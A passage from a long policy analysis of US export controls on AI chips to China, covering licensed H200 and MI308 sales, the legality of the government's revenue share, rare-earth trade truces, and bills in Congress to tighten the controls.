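If all the approved chips were H200s, they would come to more than 17 times the basic three-year cap that the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for a country such as India, and more than four times the 200,000 AI chips that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had said Huawei could make in 2025. Nvidia has said its licenses cover "small amounts" and "limited volumes", which is hard to accept unless AMD received most of the approvals.

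Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former American official, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30 percent of the chips sent to China. The four companies account for 31 percent of the chips approved, but many of those chips never shipped. Being on the list does not by itself create a license requirement, and BIS defines military end users separately. The department added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

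McGuire has a stronger case when he questions how seriously Commerce reviewed the applications. The January rule lets officials consider any national security concern, which clearly includes another department's suspicions about a buyer. The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use companies that might be smuggling fronts to help with some sales. Commerce replied that its rule imposes significant additional security requirements on applicants.

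### Beijing lets in a few, and Nvidia stops

For months, hardly any of these approvals led to deliveries. Nvidia received its first H200 licenses in February 2026, but China restricted the purchases, and Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for excess stock and orders. In May, Reuters reported that the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but none had received any. On July 14, Kessler told Mast's committee there had been "very few" shipments and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

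By then, Beijing was preparing to allow more. Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of chips for training AI models without giving up its goal of self-sufficiency. In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips the two companies were licensed to buy had to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* says many were supposed to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run them.

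On November 17, Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before, announced that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. She also said Nvidia had stopped shipping them to China and had left them out of its forecast, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

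If an H200 sells for about $25,000, $2.4 billion buys roughly 96,000 chips, or 11 percent of the number BIS had approved for both companies. Nvidia could easily afford to lose the business, which was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue it reported for the quarter.

Reuters also reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. At $25,000 each, those chips would be worth $15 billion, but Nvidia's licensed sales from May through October came to less than $3.3 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sold, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

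Beijing's restrictions alone don't explain the halt, since Nvidia had just sold $2.4 billion worth of chips despite them. The sales were also less profitable than most, because Nvidia had to pay the US government's 25 percent itself. On average, Nvidia keeps 75 cents of each dollar of revenue as gross profit. A charge of 25 percent of the sale price would reduce that to 50 cents, a third less than Nvidia would earn by selling the same chip at the same price elsewhere.

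### AMD's chips

In April 2025 the government also required a license for AMD's similar chip for China, the MI308, and AMD warned of charges of up to $800 million. In August AMD accepted the same 15 percent terms as Nvidia.

AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, almost eight times Nvidia's H20 sales in the previous quarter. The US government's 15 percent share would have been about $59 million. Chinese officials had directed most of their public criticism at Nvidia, which may have made it easier for companies to buy from AMD.

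The January rule also made AMD's much faster MI325X eligible, and the approvals that Mast published included it. The published totals combine the two companies' chips, so they don't show how AMD fared compared with Nvidia.

### The ban on export taxes

The Constitution says, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Southern delegates insisted on this clause in 1787 because they feared that a northern majority in Congress would tax their crops. The clause does not prevent the government from banning an export.

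The Supreme Court has read the Constitution's ban on export taxes strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), IBM wanted a refund of a federal tax on insurance it had bought from foreign insurers for goods it was shipping abroad. The tax also applied to many other kinds of insurance, and the government asked the Court to allow taxes that did not single out exports, but the Court refused. A charge that applies only to chips going to China singles out exports much more clearly.

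Two years later, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.*, the Court considered a harbor maintenance charge of 0.125 percent of a cargo's value, which the government called a fee for using the ports. The Court accepted that exporters can be charged for services, but only if the amount fairly matches what they use. It held that the charge was an unconstitutional tax on exports because a cargo's value is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses a harbor.

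By that standard, the 15 percent share looks like a tax. BIS does about the same work on a license for $10 million worth of chips as on one for $1 billion, but the payment for the larger license would be 100 times as large. Sales of $1.6 billion would have brought the government $240 million, more than BIS's budget for fiscal year 2026.

ECRA separately bars the government from charging a fee for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. Officials could argue that the 15 percent was due on later sales and had nothing to do with the application. That reading is possible, but it would let the government charge any amount for a license as long as it collected the money afterwards.

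Two broader defenses of the payments seem weak. The first is that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, which makes the money part of a bargain and not a tax. But they agreed because they needed licenses, and courts often stop the government from making people give up a constitutional protection in return for a benefit. The second is that a government able to ban the sale should be able to allow it for a price. But then Congress could prohibit any export and sell permission, and the ban on export taxes would mean little.

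### Turning the payment into a tariff

The 25 percent payment for the H200 is instead a tariff. Trump imposed it on January 14, 2026, on a narrow group of advanced chips that includes the H200 and MI325X. He used section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. Chips for American data centers are exempt.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the January licensing rule gives Nvidia a reason to bring chips for Chinese customers through the United States, because the same chip shipped directly from Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial. The laboratory test must also take place in the "customs territory of the United States", which appears to rule out foreign-trade zones, where companies can usually handle goods without paying import duty. Nvidia confirms that any H200 licensed for China is subject to the tariff because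 of the inspection, and says it has been unable to pass any of the cost on to customers.

The government can therefore argue that it is taxing an import, which the Constitution allows. This defense is much stronger than any it has for the 15 percent share, since importers have often paid duty on goods that later left the country. But under customs law, the government usually refunds most of that duty when the goods are exported. A tariff that exempts chips staying in American data centers but applies to chips passing through to China has the effect of an export tax. The Court looked beyond the form of a tax in the IBM case, when it treated a tax on insurance as a tax on the goods.

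The national security argument is also odd, because Section 232 is meant to deal with harmful imports, and a chip that spends a few days in a laboratory before leaving for China doesn't compete with American products. But courts have usually given presidents wide latitude under that law, so a challenge based on the ban on export taxes would probably have a better chance.

### Who could sue

The companies that pay have the clearest right to sue. The tariff on Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales could have come to $600 million if customs officials valued the chips at their full sale price. An importer could seek a refund of the tariff in the Court of International Trade, where US Shoe brought its case. A company that had paid the 15 percent share could try the Court of Federal Claims, where IBM sued.

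But Nvidia and AMD may prefer to wait before suing, because they need the same government to approve their next licenses. Suing could also bring back the presumption of denial, since the sales were allowed on the understanding that the government would be paid. Companies generally have two years to bring this kind of customs case and six years to bring most claims in the Court of Federal Claims, so a later administration could have to pay any refunds.

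Almost everyone else would struggle to challenge the payments in court. Taxpayers usually can't sue just because they think the government is raising money illegally, and individual members of Congress rarely can either. A rival chipmaker would have to show that the payments had harmed it, which would be hard because they make Nvidia's sales less profitable. Nvidia's shareholders could accuse its directors of giving away the company's money, but the directors could reply that 85 percent of the revenue was better than none.

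The payments also give officials a reason to approve applications whatever the security risk, because the government earns money from each sale. The tariff does help supporters of tight controls in one way, by giving Nvidia a reason to prefer customers outside China. But a tariff that sent the money to the laboratories doing the tests would have the same effect, and officials would have less to gain from approving another 100,000 chips.

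## Chip controls in trade negotiations with China

In 2025 and 2026 the United States also bargained over export controls with the Chinese government itself. In return it mostly wanted rare earths, a group of metals that go into strong magnets for cars, wind turbines and weapons. Trump had lifted the ban on ZTE in 2018 after Xi asked him to, but this time China could stop American factories too, by withholding rare earths.

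### Software for magnets, May to July 2025

On April 4, 2025, two days after Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. American tariffs on Chinese goods soon reached 145 percent, and Chinese tariffs on American goods reached 125 percent. After talks in Geneva in May, each side cut its rate by 115 percentage points. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) said the agreement would also "eliminate retaliation".

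The two governments were in dispute again within days. The United States complained that Chinese officials were issuing rare-earth licenses too slowly, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week because it ran out of magnets. China objected to BIS's guidance against using Huawei's Ascend chips, issued the day after the Geneva statement. In late May the United States restricted exports of ethane, jet engine parts and chip design software to China.

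Lutnick, who had not been in Geneva, joined the American team for the next round in London in June, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. reach principled consensus after in-depth, candid trade talks*. The negotiators agreed that China would issue licenses faster and that the United States would lift its newest restrictions. BIS withdrew the software letters in early July.

Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether AI chips were part of the deal. Treasury Secretary Bessent told Congress in June that the United States had not traded chips for rare earths. In July, after the government had promised to license Nvidia's H20, he called the H20 "a negotiating chip" that the United States had used in Geneva and London. Lutnick said it was part of the deal on magnets.

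### The affiliates rule and China's October controls

The truce held through the summer. On September 29, BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China Daily blamed new American restrictions for "shattering months of relative calm".

On October 9 China announced controls that went much further than those of April. They covered five more rare earths and, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Some of the terms resembled American chip rules. Officials would review case by case any request to use Chinese rare earths to make logic chips at 14 nanometers or below, or for AI with potential military uses. They would normally refuse sales to companies at least half owned by firms on China's control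 lists, the same ownership test that BIS had just adopted.

Beijing had probably prepared most of these rules already, since ten days is very little time to draft rules this detailed. The affiliates rule may have affected the timing of China's rules more than their content.

The affiliates rule also caused trouble in Europe. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List. The Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia on September 30, and China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of the company's chips. Carmakers on several continents warned of shortages.

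Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff and export controls on "any and all critical software" from November 1. Negotiators settled the terms of a truce in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and Trump and Xi confirmed it in Busan, South Korea, on October 30.

### What each side suspended

In the central exchange, according to the law firm Wiley's *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, BIS suspended the affiliates rule in return for a delay to China's October 9 controls. The United States also took 10 percentage points off its tariffs, and China promised to buy at least 25 million metric tons of soybeans a year through 2028. Most of the suspensions were to last until about November 10, 2026, and both governments have since extended them:

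| Side | Suspended measure | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Affiliates rule | January 10, 2027 |
| United States | Port fees and other measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding | January 9, 2027 |
| United States | Older "section 301" tariffs, for 178 categories of exempted goods | January 10, 2027 |
| China | October 2025 controls on rare earths, batteries and industrial diamonds | January 10, 2027 |
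| China | Ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | January 27, 2027 |
| China | Export ban on 16 American entities | January 10, 2027 |
| China | Trade and investment ban on 11 American entities | January 10, 2027 |
| China | Additional 24 percent tariff on American goods | January 10, 2027 |
| China | Port fees on US-linked ships, and sanctions on five units of the Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean | January 10, 2027 |

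*China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) is the source for the American dates, and gCaptain's *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026) is the source for most of the Chinese ones. The United States had suspended a 24 percent tariff of its own, but courts have since held the emergency tariffs invalid.

China's suspensions leave some restrictions in place. The ban on sending dual-use goods to the 16 entities has become a license requirement. Exporters must still apply to the Commerce Ministry before each shipment, and the ministry says it will approve applications that meet its requirements.

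The two governments also disagree about what China promised on minerals. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) said that China would issue general licenses amounting to "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". But China kept the licensing system of April 2025. More than six months after Busan, The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026) reported that exports of some rare earths, especially yttrium and scandium, were still tightly restricted. The White House announced that month that China would address those shortages, but S&P Global (2026) found no mention of this in Beijing's statements. The United States had to negotiate again over China's promise, even though it had already made its own concession through a published rule change that any exporter could check.

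### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the Beijing meeting, they agreed to set up councils on trade and investment, according to *Trade talks achieve positive outcomes* (Zhong, 2026).

The eighth round of trade talks took place in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23. On the last day, Bessent announced that the truce would run for two more months. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), he wanted to find out "if we could do a bigger deal" but did not promise one by January. He said China was keeping its promise on soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. After the Washington summit, the two sides proposed about $60 billion of tariff cuts but had not finalized them when they published the extensions in early November.

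The court rulings on tariffs may make export controls more tempting as a bargaining tool. The administration plans to replace the lost tariffs with new ones under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which requires an investigation first, whereas BIS can impose an export control in a day.

### China's means of retaliation

China mines more than 70 percent of the world's rare earths and refines nearly 90 percent (Kok 2026, *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*). It also produces 99 percent of the world's raw gallium, a metal used in some chips and military electronics. It began requiring licenses for gallium and germanium exports in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States more than a year later. Mineral restrictions do damage faster than chip controls, because a car plant without rare earth magnets stops within weeks, while a Chinese AI lab that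 can't buy new chips still has its old ones.

**Company lists.** A company on China's export control list can't receive Chinese dual-use goods. The unreliable entity list is harsher. It bars a company from trading with China or making new investments there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

China's regulators have often acted just before or during talks. In September 2025 they opened an anti-dumping case on American analog chips the day before negotiators met in Madrid, and announced the preliminary antitrust finding against Nvidia on the second day of the meeting. They did not approve the American software company Synopsys's $35 billion purchase of Ansys until July 2025, less than two weeks after BIS withdrew its letters on design software. The White House said after the Busan meeting that China would end its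 cases against American chip companies.

**AI technology.** On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas but not to access through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public. The United States depends much less on Chinese AI than on Chinese magnets, so these controls are a weaker threat than restrictions on minerals, at least for now.

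China has continued to use these tools during the truce. In June 2026, after the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and other companies to its list of alleged Chinese military companies, China barred dual-use exports to 10 American firms and banned 46 from government contracts. Analysts told Kok that this was largely symbolic, since American law already stops some of the 46 from selling weapons to China. In August China tightened controls on drones and their parts, in response to restrictions by the American telecommunications regulator. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) quotes the Commerce Ministry calling its measures "overall restrained".

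### A new chip rule during the truce

BIS released its rule on remote access to AI chips a week after it extended the suspension of the affiliates rule. The remote access rule took effect on November 19, 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

China's Foreign Ministry called the US rule restricting remote access to advanced chips "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed. It asked for talks and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi left the dispute unresolved in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a license,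 according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

On November 24, China extended its suspension of the gallium ban, three days before it was due to end. It could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) gives several possible reasons for this restraint: Xi wants calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027, Trump had just lobbied Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive, and Beijing was waiting to see how strictly BIS would enforce the rule. The stakes are large, because one forecast had China getting nearly a third of its advanced computing from rented data centers abroad by the end of 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping "a re-escalation switch" in case the next American measure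 went further.

### Should security controls be for sale?

Many supporters of tight controls think the United States should never bargain over them. In Beijing in August 2023, President Biden's Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, refused Chinese requests to ease the controls and said that Washington does not negotiate over national security. Supporters of this position argue that if a chip helps an adversary build weapons, Chinese purchases of soybeans don't make it safe to sell. They also argue that bargaining teaches China that retaliation works, and that it is harder to ask the Dutch to give up sales for security when Washington will trade similar controls for farm exports.

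People who favor bargaining answer that some controls matter much more than others. The May 2025 letters restricting chip-design software covered customers designing ordinary chips, so Washington gave up little security by withdrawing them. They add that a shortage of magnets for American weapons is also a security problem, and that a control loses its bargaining value as China builds substitutes, so a government that waits too long to trade it may get nothing in return.

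The London deal is the best evidence that export controls can work as bargaining tools. The United States restricted chip design software, ethane and engine parts, then lifted the restrictions in exchange for more rare-earth magnets from China. But China also gained access to Nvidia's H20 chip, and both countries weaken their leverage by using it. The software restrictions pushed Chinese designers toward domestic tools, and China's limits on rare earths led the US government to buy stakes in two American producers, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth.

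The Busan deal supports the opponents' argument. BIS suspended its remedy for evasion to get rid of Chinese measures that were less than a month old. By January 10 the suspension will have lasted 14 months, plenty of time for a listed company to reduce its stakes to 49 percent.

A truce can also discourage new controls that the United States has not formally agreed to forgo. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that officials had told BIS to avoid tough measures against China while talks continued. Similar caution may explain the pause in Entity List additions after Busan, though it is impossible to say how many companies BIS would otherwise have listed.

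This caution appears to have been at least partly unnecessary, since BIS imposed a major control in November 2026 and China kept the truce. But only a few weeks have passed, and Beijing may still respond. China has itself blocked most H200 purchases, so offering to sell it more of those chips would probably win few concessions. Beijing would value access to chipmaking machines or rented chips much more, but the controls on those are the ones American security officials would least like to trade away.

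Separating temporary bargaining measures from lasting security controls would help, but BIS gives a security reason for both, and Chinese officials can only find out which ones are negotiable by pressing for concessions. The affiliates rule and China's October controls can both return on January 10, so BIS will find it hard to decide on the merits alone whether to reinstate the rule.

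## Bills in Congress to tighten or loosen the controls

BIS can lift a chip control as quickly as it imposed it, because ECRA leaves the limits and the license policy to the executive branch. In 2025, for example, the government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China and reversed the decision three months later. Many members of Congress in both parties want to write some of the controls into a statute, which a president could not suspend as part of a trade deal.

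### The GAIN AI Act

The first serious attempt was the GAIN AI Act, written by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. congress.wiki's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* describes a license requirement for data center chips going to China and other countries of concern. Chipmakers would also have had to serve American customers before exporting to those countries. Nvidia said that it already did so and that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. Microsoft, a major buyer of Nvidia's chips, supported the bill.

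The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of its annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The vote was 77 to 20, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025), but it covered the whole bill, so it shows little about how many senators supported the chip measure itself. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped the measure that December after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House.

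Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill. Nvidia reported spending about that much on all its federal lobbying in 2025, so it probably spent less on this bill.

### The AI Overwatch Act

On December 19, 2025, eleven days after Trump announced the H200 sales, Brian Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in the House. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compared the bill to Congress's oversight of arms sales. Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026.

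Over two days shortly before that vote, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill online. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, notes that they used similar phrases and that two made the same typing error, which suggests a shared script. Nobody has shown who paid for the campaign, if anyone did, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to it.

Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate version in April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) sorts data center chips into two groups:

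- **Restricted chips.** BIS would have to refuse every application to sell these to companies located or headquartered in China or another country of concern. The group includes any chip with a TPP of at least 21,000, or with a performance density of at least 21 and a TPP of at least 1,600. For chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, the TPP limit drops to 4,800, and lower still for dense chips.
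- **Other covered chips.** BIS could license these, but only after giving two congressional committees 30 days' notice, or 60 in the summer. The group includes the H200, and any data center chip with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s.

With each notice, BIS would have to send the application, the proposed license and several certifications. One is that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. BIS could hardly certify that about Tencent or Alibaba while both are on the Defense Department's list of alleged military companies. A literal reading of the April text would come close to banning the H200 too.

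The bill would also cancel existing licenses and freeze new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Department sends Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so Commerce could end the freeze quickly or make it last for years.

In June, Mast offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the House defense bill, published as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It adds that Congress can stop a license by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. The president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions under the arms sales law that Mast used as a model, and Khawam found that none had blocked a sale. Mast's text also lacks the fast-track procedure that lets senators force a vote on an arms sale.

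The version that went into the Senate defense bill in July seems milder. *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a release from Banks's office carried by WBIW, describes an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips and lists certifications about American supply, foundry capacity, existing limits on buyers and unauthorized remote access. These certifications closely resemble what exporters must already promise under the January 2026 rule.

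### Testing the limits on future chips

The lower limit for new chips is meant to stop Nvidia from designing another chip that, like the H20, falls just within the rules. The table applies the April text to three real chips and two hypothetical data center chips that go on sale in 2027.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Result for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 22 | 8,000 | Banned |
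| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | License possible |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | License possible |
| New chip A | 5,000 | 6 | 4,000 | Banned |
| New chip B | 2,368 | 2.9 | 8,000 | License possible |

BIS would have to refuse licenses for Chip A but could still license the H200, which has more than three times the computing power. This is meant to shrink China's choice of American chips over time without any new decision in Washington. Nvidia will eventually stop making the H200, and any replacement with a TPP of 4,800 or more would fall under the ban.

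The bill would not ban chip B because its limits on new chips are based on TPP and density but not memory speed, the same omission that made the H20 so useful. By the earlier single-user formula, chip B could generate up to 114 tokens per second from a 70-gigabyte model, compared with 48 for an H100. BIS would still have to notify Congress before licensing chip B, but an administration that wanted to allow sales could.

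Chinese progress could also make the 21,000 limit obsolete. In September 2025 Huawei published a schedule for two chips whose planned speeds give TPPs of about 16,000 in late 2027 and 32,000 in late 2028. If the defense bill became law in December 2026, an 18-month ban would end in mid-2028, before the second chip was due. But the April text has no end date for the ban, and BIS could not change the limits until two years after Commerce submitted its strategy. By then the law might be stopping Nvidia from selling chips slower than Huawei's best, although Huawei might still be unable to make many of them.

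### The Chip Security Act

Export licenses are of little use if nobody knows where the chips go afterwards. A text of the Chip Security Act from the House Rules Committee (2025) would have given the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips permit "location verification".

One way to do this is to time a chip's replies. A server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, using a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so

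maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometers away. The nearest large Chinese island, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the mainland. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because the network may be busy.

The bill has since become more flexible. The March 2026 committee text, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would let Commerce accept periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's site instead of tracking. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the inspections need not be random, which gives a smuggler time to prepare. The thousands of replica servers in the New York case suggest that the objection is right. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered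 a version for the defense bill that starts with a study of which mechanisms would work (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

Nvidia may do part of this without a law. It announced on November 30 that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Only a law or a BIS rule would make AMD's customers run similar software or keep Nvidia from dropping the requirement.

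### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls with US ones. If Trump signed it in late December, the deadline would fall in May 2027.

The deadline addresses American toolmakers' complaint that the sales they have to give up go to foreign rivals. It would also give Chinese factories five months to place orders, as they did before the Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023. If the allies refused to act, Washington would have to apply its foreign direct product rules to companies in the Netherlands and Japan, which are now exempt from those on chipmaking equipment.

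Negotiators have softened the provision on servicing. Faisal reports that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned it from servicing them. ASML has less to lose than before, since it expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year, down from 36 percent in 2024. But the Dutch government would still have to accept US officials deciding which of these repairs ASML may make.

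China objected to all three bills in July. An embassy spokesman warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Remote access and faster exports to allies

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS control foreigners' use of restricted chips over a network. This would include chips rented inside the United States, which the November rule appears not to cover. The defense package also contains remote-access language backed by Senator Dave McCormick. Explicit statutory authority would help BIS even where its rule already applies, because a data center operator could otherwise argue that ECRA covers shipments but not rentals.

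The main proposal to loosen controls is part of the AI Overwatch Act. It would exempt "trusted" American companies from the current chip license requirements outside China, Macau and the other embargoed countries, as long as they kept ownership and control of the chips. Amazon, for example, could then build a data center in Saudi Arabia without waiting for individual licenses. To qualify, a company would have to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States, meet security standards and know its customers. Owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of the company.

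FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) presents the exemption as a way to speed exports to allies. It would help American cloud companies much more than allied ones, because the bill only requires BIS to consider extending the exemption to companies in allied countries.

### The defense bill in December 2026

Supporters chose the defense bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Supporters still lacked the approval of Tim Scott, which mattered because his Banking Committee handles export controls in the Senate. He gave it on December 3, and Politico called this "a significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).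 Bloomberg, as relayed by Faisal, reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts, and that the final text could appear within days.

Nvidia seems to have changed its position late. According to Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, the two companies were still lobbying the administration in September to remove or weaken the provisions. At the December 3 hearing, Banks raised Huang's opposition to the GAIN AI Act and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Nvidia has less to lose by supporting the act now that it has stopped shipping H200s to China.

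By early December, Trump had not said publicly whether he would accept the three bills. His adviser David Sacks had agreed in January with a post calling the AI Overwatch Act an attack on presidential authority. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65 percent. The GAIN AI Act had also been in a Senate defense bill, but negotiators removed it.

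No vote on the final text had taken place by December 7, when IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Banks was still urging the Senate to act. He cited a poll in which 57 percent of Americans supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips and 36 percent opposed them. Scott said in an interview that day that the three bills could accompany the next legislation Congress passes, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China*.

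### Should the controls be in a statute?

Companies and foreign governments will press a president who can lift a control to do so. If the law banned Blackwell sales, Trump could truthfully tell Xi that he had no power to allow them, and chipmakers could plan around a rule that would still apply after the next summit. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" while claiming to want to win the AI race.

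Congress can tighten or loosen the controls because the Constitution lets it regulate foreign commerce, and presidents control exports under authority that Congress has delegated. Khawam cites as a precedent the defense bill for fiscal year 1999, in which Congress reclassified commercial satellites as defense articles and moved their licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department.

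The satellite law is also the best example of the risk of writing controls into a statute. European manufacturers had already begun designing satellites without American parts, but Congress did not let the president relax the controls until January 2013. The computer limits of the 1990s were also slow to change. Under the 1997 law, a president at first had to wait 180 days after notifying Congress before raising the limit, at a time when ordinary computers could double in speed in about 18 months.

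The AI Overwatch Act would slow down licenses, but BIS could still add restrictions overnight by rule or letter under its existing powers, so the objection that the bill would slow the government down is weaker than it first appears. The loss of diplomatic flexibility is more serious, particularly under the MATCH Act, because Dutch officials may find it harder to agree to controls under a public American deadline than in private talks.

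Khawam prefers requiring notice to Congress for exports of all advanced chips to banning any of them, because a notice requirement can stay useful after the threat assessment behind a ban is out of date. Congressional review of arms sales is most useful before the formal notice, when committee staff get confidential briefings and the State Department usually holds back a sale that a senior member opposes. This custom is voluntary, though, and the administration bypassed it in February 2025 to send Israel $8 billion worth of arms.

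Advance notice would still give Congress time to review licenses before they take effect, which it lacked in 2026. Mast published his committee's license records only after BIS had issued the licenses. Under his bill, the committees would have seen Tencent's application and the government's reasons for approving it a month before any license took effect. BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year, few enough for committee staff to read. The notice requirement could therefore reasonably be permanent, but a ban based on today's chips needs a time limit, such as the 18 months in the Senate's July version.

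## Measuring what the controls have done

Nobody has measured well what four years of controls have achieved, though Congress may soon write chip limits into law. Researchers can't observe what Chinese companies would have bought if they had stayed free to buy American chips after October 2022, so every estimate of the controls' effect depends on a guess.

Nvidia's past sales allow a rough estimate of how many chips China might buy without the controls. The company said in November 2023 that 20 to 25 percent of its data center revenue had been coming from China and the other restricted destinations. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. If Chinese customers still bought a fifth of that, they would get the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about five times what Huawei will probably make.

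Chinese companies might not have had the money to buy a fifth of Nvidia's output, which would cost roughly $47 billion at about $40,000 a chip. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. China would therefore be somewhat short of computing power even without the controls.

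### China's computing power

Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. The measure leaves out memory, networking and software, so it tends to overstate the performance of Chinese chips.

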